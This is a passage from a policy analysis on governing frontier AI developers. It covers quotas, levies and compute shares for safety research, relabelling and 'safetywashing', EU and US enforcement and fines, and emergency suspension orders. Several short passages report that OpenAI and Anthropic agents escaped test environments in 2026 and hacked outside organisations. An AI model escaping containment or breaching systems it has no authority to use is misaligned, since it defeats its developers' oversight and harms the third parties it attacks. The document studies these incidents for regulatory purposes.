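The demand does not specify which spending counts as the budget. In Scimex's press release about the paper, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the demand is for one-third of companies' "budgets", which could include the cost of serving customers. The definition makes a large difference to the amount required. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and the rest on staff and other costs.

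| Budget used | Amount | One-third |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Everything except computing for customers | $7.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| All spending | $9.7 billion | $3.2 billion |

The paper also describes one-third as "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities, but in a budget split only between the two, safety would get half as much as capabilities. A broad range of research would count, including reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks as well as making models controllable, so a company could meet much of the target without studying catastrophic risk.

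OpenAI's voluntary 2023 pledge shows why the wording of a funding commitment matters. The company promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. This wording fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5 percent of the total by 2026. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received its promised share. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, and no outsider had a right to inspect the records.

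More recent pledges do not specify funding amounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that six companies accepted in December 2026. Each company must form an internal safety team by 31 December, but none of the listed commitments sets a budget, so a two-person team would apparently meet the requirement.

### Five legal forms

To support safety research, a legislature can require developers to fund it themselves, collect the money from them, use general tax revenue, offer tax incentives for spending on it, or provide computing power.

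| Form | Who chooses the research? | Who can check? | How can someone evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | The developer | An auditor with access to accounts and computing records | Relabel existing work as safety research |
| Levy paid into a public fund | The fund's board and reviewers | Tax officials check payments, and public auditors check grants | Move spending to a company outside the levy |
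| Appropriations and grants | A public agency | The legislature and its auditors | Rename existing programmes, or never provide the authorised money |
| Tax credit | The company | The tax authority | Claim for ordinary product work |
| Computing power | A public panel or the company that donates it | An auditor with access to usage records | Donate old chips or value them at an inflated price |

Developers gain far more from relabelling product work as safety research under a quota than under a levy that exempts safety research. Relabelling $1 billion of product work avoids $1 billion of new spending under a quota, but saves $10 million under a 1 percent levy. A levy on all AI spending removes even that incentive, because nobody has to define safety research until the fund awards grants, when reviewers can judge each proposal.

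A levy at that rate raises much less money, however. A developer that spends $12 billion a year would pay $120 million. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones raised another possibility, a tax on AI chips. Officials could collect it from a few sellers, but hospitals and universities that buy the same chips would also pay unless the law exempted them.

Grants let a legislature pay for work that no company would choose to do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the June discussion draft would create prize competitions on subjects including interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The draft would also give a shared national computing resource for AI researchers a basis in law. This resource would serve AI research in general, so safety researchers would still need a reserved share.

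Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard. Both pay for results, so an applicant can't win just by labelling its work "safety". But someone must first write a test that identifies a good result, which is difficult because the lack of such tests is one of the problems the research needs to solve.

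A quota can apply to computing power rather than money. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that developers use a minimum share of their compute for published safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. The share would start at about 5 percent and might rise to 25 percent. The proposal is partly meant to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so it would pair the 25 percent share with a requirement to use 70 percent of compute for customers, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

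Without that second requirement, a developer could take all the extra safety compute from its customers and develop new capabilities as fast as before. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research. The better source is the one that reduces risk more per unit of service customers lose. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better models for customers.

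In Gan's baseline, it is better to take compute for safety research from customers than from capability research if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually releases. Taking it from capability research becomes better once research uses more than about 64 percent of compute. One frontier developer seems to be past that point, since serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in 2026, according to its accounts. These thresholds depend on assumptions about risk that nobody has measured, so they support specifying where the compute comes from, but not putting exact numbers in a statute.

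### What counts as safety research

A quota also needs a definition that an auditor can apply. Many activities make a model both safer and easier to sell.

| Activity | Why it might count | Why it might not | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | The model is less likely to do something its user didn't intend | Customers won't pay for a model that ignores them | Exclude routine training, but count published research on its failures |
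| Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave | It finds weaknesses before attackers do | It is a normal part of preparing a product | Count new methods, not routine testing |
| Interpretability | It may reveal dangerous reasoning that tests miss | It can also help engineers improve performance | Count it if the developer publishes the results |
| Weight security | It makes theft of a dangerous model harder | The developer is protecting its own property | Count research on methods others can use, but not guards or ordinary software |
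| Evaluations | They can reveal dangerous capabilities | The law may already require them, and a test score can guide training | Count new methods, not tests the developer must run anyway |

The FRONTIER Act sets no quota for safety research spending, and its spending measure would not support one. The bill defines AI-related development expenditures as the cost of "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This total works for sorting developers into tiers, but a developer could report $12 billion whether it spent $4 billion on safety research or nothing. Congress could base a levy on this total, but a quota would need a separate definition of safety research spending and separate accounts for it.

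A definition of safety research based on purpose alone is easy to manipulate, because only the developer knows why it ran an experiment. AI Futures Project proposes requiring publication instead. If a developer had to publish the code and results from its safety compute, any capability research done with that compute would also help its competitors, who would have paid nothing for it.

Publication has its own cost. If researchers must publish everything, their employer may keep its newest models and methods out of their experiments, and the work becomes less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal would therefore let auditors approve redactions while making sure that any capability advances still come out. A law would also need an exception for findings that help attackers, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. A drafter could write:

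"Safety research means research whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models and whose methods and results the developer publishes within 12 months, except redactions the Office approves. It excludes routine product development, routine security and any work that another legal duty requires."

Auditors can check computing records more easily than motives. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log details of each job, such as its type and chip-hours. They accept that the basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but estimate that extra measures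 could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed a 5 percent safety quota and would be nearly a quarter of a 25 percent quota.

### The safetywashing critique

Even accurate records can't show whether safety research makes models safer or merely more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. For dozens of language models, it combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

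Scores on many safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthful answers, closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score, and report progress in safety without doing any safety research. On other benchmarks, scores were unrelated to capability, or more capable models did worse, as on tests of hazardous knowledge. The paper proposed that safety research focus on goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

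One reply is that a correlation across models doesn't show that safety research causes capability gains, because larger models may be better at many things, including answering questions truthfully. A second reply is that an improvement can reduce risk even if it also makes a product more useful.

Both replies are right, but neither justifies funding the work through a quota, because companies already have a commercial reason to do research that improves their products. Dedicated funding adds most for research that companies have no commercial reason to do.

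Later evidence suggests that some risks will not disappear as models improve. According to the think tank IFP, the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 were several unreleased models working together, and greater ability made that incident possible. The overlap between safety and capability research also remains a problem. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Its projections assume that a 25 percent safety quota would help capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute. If only 5 percent of compute officially went to capabilities, this spillover benefit would double the effective amount.

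A fund can use the test in *Safetywashing* to screen claims of progress. For example, if a developer's score on a truthfulness benchmark rises from 60 to 70, but other models of the same general ability typically score 69, the fund should credit the safety work with about one point rather than ten. Reviewers should not require this comparison for every grant, because it would be unfair to basic research that has no score yet.

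### Making sure the money is new

Under a one-third quota, a developer that spends $12 billion a year on AI research owes

$12 billion ÷ 3 = $4 billion

If it relabels $2.5 billion of existing work as safety research, it has to find only

$4 billion − $2.5 billion = $1.5 billion

Only the $1.5 billion is *additional*, meaning it funds research that would not have happened without the law. If the developer had already planned to increase safety spending by $500 million, the additional amount falls to $1 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.

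A tax credit has the same weakness, and taxpayers bear the cost. A 20 percent credit on the full $4 billion would cost the government $800 million, of which $500 million would reward relabelled work. A credit on only the $1.5 billion increase would cost $300 million. Companies do relabel spending in response to such incentives. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. It estimates that about 24 percent of the research spending firms reported was relabelled expenses.

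A law could count only spending above each developer's past level, but this penalises the developers that acted first. Suppose one developer already spends $2.5 billion on safety research and another spends $200 million. A duty to add $1.5 billion would take the first to $4 billion and the second to only $1.7 billion. Requiring the same share from every developer would be fairer. To expose developers that relabel other work as safety research, the law could make them restate their previous three years' accounts under the new definition. A sudden jump in safety spending with no new staff or compute would then be easy to see.

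Governments can also replace old money with new. If a levy raises $500 million and the legislature cuts its existing research grants by $400 million, researchers gain only $100 million. American drug regulation has a tested way to limit this. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the Act protects the money in three ways:

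- The FDA must refund the fees for any year in which its other funding for salaries and expenses falls below a base year's level, adjusted for inflation.
- The FDA must keep spending about as much of its other money on drug review as it did in the base year, also adjusted.
- The FDA can spend the fees only on drug review, and only as Congress provides in spending laws.

The base year was originally 1992 and is now 1997. These clauses stop Congress and the FDA from using the fees to replace the original public funding, but they don't require that funding to grow. Fees now pay for most of the review programme. Congress must also renew the system every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry, which gives companies a regular opportunity to influence their regulator.

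An AI fund could borrow the first clause:

"The Fund may spend levy receipts in a fiscal year only if Congress has appropriated from other revenue at least as much for safety research as in the base year, adjusted for inflation."

The clause protects funding only up to the amount spent in the base year. The FDA had a large drug-review budget before the fees began, but if a government spends almost nothing on AI safety research in the base year, the clause will protect almost nothing. The statute should therefore set a minimum in dollars.

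### How fast the field can grow, and who controls it

Required funding can grow faster than researchers' capacity to use it well. If five developers each owed $4 billion a year, the total would be $20 billion. Suppose the world had 2,000 experienced safety researchers and each could make good use of $2 million a year for salaries, assistants and computing. Together they could absorb $4 billion, or one developer's share. The other $16 billion would probably go to higher pay, rushed projects and other work relabelled as safety research.

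AI may ease the shortage of trained safety researchers. IFP cites an experiment on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. If that holds for other problems, a fund could buy computing power to do research without waiting years to train people. It would still need people to choose the problems and check the results, especially when the model doing the research is the kind being studied.

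A drafter can allow for uncertain capacity by starting with a low share and letting developers carry unspent money forward for a year or two. The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would instead tie increases in the share to a capability index. The quota would reach 25 percent of compute at a score of 205; a leading public model scored 169 in autumn 2026. This would postpone the cost until models are more dangerous, but the largest increase would come when there was least time to use it. The 25 percent figure comes from safety's share of the cost of building nuclear plants, which is weak evidence for the right share of AI research.

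Under a spending quota, a developer can fund research that makes its models look safe and drop a project that threatens a release. Publishing results reduces the first problem but not the second, because a cancelled project may have nothing to publish. A public fund gives researchers more independence if contributors can't choose recipients, edit findings or withdraw money after a bad result. Large developers could supply expert advice without voting on grants. Researchers would also need a right to test current models, because a developer could otherwise block a publicly funded study by refusing access.

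### What governments and companies fund now

Current programmes are small compared with these proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a dedicated public fund with industry contributions. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The February figure is roughly 0.4 percent of Anthropic's total spending in 2025.

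| Programme | Sum | How it selects work |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | About £27 million by February 2026 | Open competition with expert review, for grants of £50,000 to £1 million; 60 projects in the first round |
| EU AI Office safety contracts | About €9 million, tendered in 2025 | Competitive tenders for technical help with named risks, including loss of control |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by four developers and philanthropists | More than $10 million, announced in 2023 | Calls for proposals, managed since 2025 by the developers' own industry body |
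| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million planned | The foundation's staff choose from proposals in 21 research areas |

The EU contracts mainly help the AI Office evaluate models, so they are closer to service purchases than to funding for open research. The AI Safety Fund is the least independent of the four, because the developers' own industry body manages grants for research on their products. The Alignment Project also takes company money, but a government institute runs the competition.

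American federal plans are less definite. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but gave no budget. IFP recommended in August 2026 that DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research on verification technology, which could show outsiders how a developer uses its chips. Such tools would make a compute quota easier to enforce. IFP also proposed prizes paid for by philanthropists.

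No reliable public figure shows what share of their spending the leading laboratories devote to safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs has no safety category. Gan's figure of 5 percent of compute is a modeling assumption. Larsen and Dean's (2026) blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* includes an example disclosure with illustrative figures of 4 percent for research outside capabilities and another 4 percent for running safety filters.

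A legislature can't tell whether a one-third quota would double safety research or multiply it by ten unless it knows how much developers already do. It could first require every large developer to report safety spending and compute under a common definition, with an outside audit, and set the quota after two years of reports. In the meantime, a small levy could fund independent research, because the government can collect it without knowing what any developer already spends on safety.

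## Enforcing the rules, from information request to fine or suspension

A developer that hides an incident or refuses access to an evaluator has broken its duty, but it faces no consequence until someone discovers the breach, proves it and imposes one. In the EU, the Commission does all three, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive the reports, the Attorney General would bring the cases, and a judge would set the fines. Commerce could act alone only by issuing an emergency order.

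### How the EU investigates and fines a provider

The AI Act gives the European Commission its powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out much of the procedure for using those powers.

A case normally starts when the Commission requests information from a provider. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers leave doubts, it can evaluate the model. It can take both steps before opening formal proceedings, so a provider may spend months answering questions first.

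If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores either request. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information turns out to be misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

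The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. It therefore could not issue an order against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule. In practice, it could usually base the finding on the provider's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

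The regulation sets no time limit for an interim measure, so a temporary ban could last as long as the investigation. A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to impose one, because the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation can fill in a law's details but can't add to its essential elements. The Commission could reply that the Act already allows it to request a model's withdrawal. A legislature can avoid both problems by putting the interim power in the statute and limiting how long each measure can last.

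Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can ignore late submissions, but it can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. Three weeks is short for a technical dispute about how a model behaved, particularly because the provider can't see the Commission's file until it receives the findings.

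The provider then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not pass on its contents. This protects a rival company or a security researcher who gave evidence. But the people best able to explain a strange test result are often the provider's own engineers, who may see only the redacted version. The outside experts have one week to request a version they can share with the provider, and the Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases.

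The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the breach.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request for information on 1 October 2029, the deadline would move from 2031 to 2034. Another request in 2033 would extend it only to 1 October 2036, because of the ten-year limit. Time spent in the EU's courts doesn't count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can restart too.

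Experience with a similar law suggests that fines will come slowly. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, in December 2025. It fined X €120 million, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, a provider would probably have replaced an AI model several times before being fined for it.

### The first EU cases

The AI Office sent requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. More requests followed in October, about the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had hacked other organisations that summer. Euronews first reported these on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and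 whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies. This had not changed by 6 December, when Stanciuc published.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. The main dispute is about the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, which helps the companies if the models were unreleased, but not if customers were already using them.

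The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the agents' contact with real organisations over the internet counts as such testing. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these agents got out of a laboratory by accident. The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its release or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider could answer that Article 55 applies only to models the Act covers, so the dispute would again depend on whether the exemption applies.

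Drafters elsewhere can resolve this with one sentence: "The exemption for research and testing does not apply to conduct by a frontier model that affects computer systems its developer has no authority to use."

The companies may also have a defence based on dates. OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, before the Commission could fine providers, and could argue that a fine for July's conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would then need to show an infringement that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate in the autumn. An incomplete answer to the October request would be a new infringement, so the replies matter even if the Commission cannot fine the earlier conduct.

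### Civil penalties in the United States

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that breaks a transparency or reporting duty would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The same maximum applies to very large developers that break their duties towards verifiers. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. The yearly total is about 0.4 percent of the $1 billion of AI spending that brings a company into the registration tier.

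Only the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can sue for these penalties. They can also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply. A state can therefore sue even if the federal government prefers to protect a favoured company, but the state's case stops if the Attorney General later sues over the same violation. It can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end both.

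The bill lacks a step at each end of this process. The Under Secretary has no general power to demand documents from a developer, as the European Commission does. For very large developers, the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials largely fill the gap. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident may leave the Under Secretary with nothing to read. The Attorney General could obtain documents after filing a lawsuit, but needs some evidence to file one. A drafter could add:

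"The Under Secretary may require a frontier developer to produce documents and answer questions relevant to a suspected violation, within a period of at least 10 days."

The other missing step is a corrective order for a serious problem that isn't yet an emergency. Because the bill doesn't penalise inadequate safeguards, the government would have to wait until the risk became imminent. The EU's power to request safeguards covers this middle ground. An American equivalent might read:

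If a verifier or a government test finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the Under Secretary may order the developer to take specific corrective action, giving it at least 14 days to comply. The developer may appeal to a court, but the order remains in force unless the court suspends it.

State penalties are lower. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. SB 53 has no clause that makes each day a separate violation, so a developer that released a model 30 days before publishing the required report could argue that it had broken the law only once.

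### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion gains $200 million by releasing a model 30 days early, in breach of the law. If it cares only about money, a fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that it will have to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. The chance must therefore be greater than *G*/*F*.

A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $30 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay, it would still be $170 million better off. A 3 percent fine is $600 million, which deters the developer only if the chance of paying exceeds

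$200 million ÷ $600 million = 1/3

| Law | Maximum for this breach | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Can't deter at any probability |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Can't deter at any probability |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 30 days | $30 million | Can't deter at any probability |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $600 million | More than 33 percent |

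The European figure makes the AI Act look somewhat stronger than it is, because the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum. A 1 percent fine would be $200 million, so the developer would at worst break even. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the developer expects to pay in three years and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $600 million fine is worth about $451 million today, and the chance of a fine needed to deter it rises to 44 percent.

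The American penalties add up if a release breaks several duties at once. Seven separate violations lasting 30 days each would cost up to $210 million, slightly more than the gain. But to reach that total, the Attorney General would have to prove all seven, and the judge would have to impose the maximum for each.

Better detection also deters far more when the fine is large. If closer monitoring raises the chance of paying from 20 to 40 percent, the expected European fine rises from $120 million to $240 million, which is enough to change the decision. The expected American penalty rises only from $6 million to $12 million.

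Daily penalties work much better against a refusal to cooperate. A developer that withholds documents from its verifier may gain little from each day of delay, and a year of refusal could cost it $365 million. The European minimum is severe for a small company. The research lab in the earlier example, which had $30 million of revenue over three years, could face a fine larger than a year's revenue.

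Money isn't the only consideration. A developer caught breaking a safety law may lose customers or face private lawsuits, and its executives may simply want to obey. A legislature that relies on fines should still set them high enough to work on a developer with none of these concerns. An evaluation bill in the US Senate makes $1 million a day the *minimum* fine for deploying an advanced system without complying, which would let a court go higher. Another option is to tie the penalty to the gain:

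"A court may instead impose a penalty of up to three times the amount that the developer gained from the violation."

In the example, this would allow a $600 million penalty, the same as in the EU. American criminal law already allows fines of up to twice an offender's gain. However, it is harder to prove how much of a model's revenue came from releasing it early than to look up turnover in the company's accounts.

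None of these sums includes the harm that a release might do to other people. If the expected loss from releasing the early model were $2 billion, as in the earlier example, that harm would be more than three times the maximum European fine. The government would then have more reason to stop the release than to set a fine for it.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model whose development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only some uses, users or means of access. For example, it could block anonymous accounts but keep the model available to hospitals.

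The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before the order was issued, the developer would get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. In that case the Secretary would have to give written reasons and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days.

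The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which use the same phrase for suspending a supplier, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer.

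If the hearing goes ahead, the provisional order ends seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever is sooner. The table counts from the day the developer receives the order and assumes that the Secretary decides on time but issues no final order.

| When the developer requests a hearing | Latest decision | Latest end of provisional order |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
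| Never | No hearing | Day 45 |

A developer has good reason to ask at once. If it doesn't ask, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the 10 days are over. If it does, the Secretary must decide on the request before issuing a final order, and any delay works against the government because the provisional order still ends on day 45.

A final order needs a full written finding. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, it also needs a technical assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, making a new finding on the current facts each time. A provisional order and one final order could together suspend a model for 135 days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary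 must lift it once the developer meets them. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's application to end an order.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge can't overturn it just because they view the technical evidence differently.

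Courts have much less power over provisional orders. Except on constitutional claims, they may not review one until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire instead, that review never becomes available, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for 45 days without any judge examining the evidence. At the earlier example's rate of $200 million for 30 days, that would cost the developer $300 million.

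The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but courts might have no power to enforce that ban. One clause lets developers sue over restrictions that don't follow the bill's procedure, while another bars courts from reviewing provisional orders. Congress could fix both problems by allowing review of any provisional order after 14 days. In an emergency, the Secretary would still have two weeks to act before a judge became involved. Review matters more because the bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" so loosely that a remote danger might qualify.

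The penalty for breaking an emergency order is up to $10 million per violation per day. In the deterrence example, 30 days would cost $300 million, so a developer motivated only by money would obey if it expected at least a two-thirds chance of having to pay. A chance that high is realistic for a public release, since the government would be watching the model it had just suspended. Wilful violations are also criminal, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and the bill allows up to 10 years in prison. Internal use is harder to observe, and the bill gives the Secretary no power to inspect developers to check that it has stopped.

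### Acting without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 without waiting for Congress to act. The order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most advanced models. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), earlier drafts set the access period at 90 days, and the final order reduced it to 30.

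Section 3(c) of the order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the section still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because it provides for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another means, a confidential letter to Anthropic. The department told the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone and restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

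Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. The department used its power to notify an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

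A deeper problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

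The department's best reply is that access could amount to a release if it lets someone copy the model's capabilities through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. Harvard Law Review considers ordinary software a closer comparison. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules exclude such programs from deemed exports.

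Other powers are no better suited to the task. In May 2025 the department rescinded the rule that would have created a controlled category for model weights. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release. The export-control statute is an obstacle to the suit because it excludes most decisions from ordinary judicial review. Litigants usually have to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

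On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This left even less to challenge, because OpenAI agreed to it at the government's request and there was therefore no published order for a court to review.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, and it remains secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, also describes the result as de facto licensing. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

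People who disagree about regulation in general criticized the order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it had created involuntary preapproval under another name. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of its models. No public evidence confirms or rules this out. That is part of the problem, because without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell an honest emergency from a political reprisal.

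The administration did act quickly, within days of Anthropic's release, while the European Commission had not opened a case five months after the OpenAI breach became public. That speed mattered if the models were as dangerous as officials feared, but a statute with a proper emergency power would also allow much of it.

| | EU interim measure | FRONTIER Act provisional order | Export-control letter |
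|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Apparent breach and urgent risk of serious damage | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Risk of a restricted military-intelligence use |
| Takes effect | On notifying the provider | On serving the developer | On informing the company |
| Time limit | None in the regulation | 45 days | None fixed in advance |
| Court review | Available at once in the EU's courts | Constitutional claims only, until a final order | Very limited |
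| Publicity | No duty to publish | Congress within three days | Secret until Bloomberg published it |

All three can work within a day, so the letter's only real advantage was that it needed no new law. But it left Anthropic and its customers with no stated end date and little prospect of a timely court decision. Other developers couldn't learn from the episode which capabilities or safeguards would lead to the same treatment. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider effect as "major uncertainty" from interventions without clear rules. A developer facing that uncertainty may withhold a useful model unnecessarily, or spend more effort on its relations with officials than on safeguards.

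The letter was also poorly matched to the danger. If the fear was that the models could help with cyberattacks, a ban on foreigners would leave American criminals with access. Export controls are even weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

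The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a repeat. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court a restriction imposed any other way. But the clause would apply only if such a risk was the government's stated reason or could be proved to be a substantial part of its real motive. The June letter referred to military intelligence. If a future letter did the same, the developer would have to prove the real motive.

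Congress could close this gap by covering any restriction based on a model's capabilities, with an exception for exports of chips and model weights to preserve ordinary export control. The government would then have to use the emergency procedure, which requires written reasons and has a 45-day limit, whenever it wanted to cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's own computers.

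## Putting duties, deadlines and state laws in a workable order

A fine works only if the duty behind it has taken effect and someone can tell whether a developer has met it. Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Most of the obligations depend on measurement methods, definitions and qualified assessors that will take years to produce. Preemption depends on none of these, so Congress could displace the state laws long before it had a working replacement.

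### What has to come first

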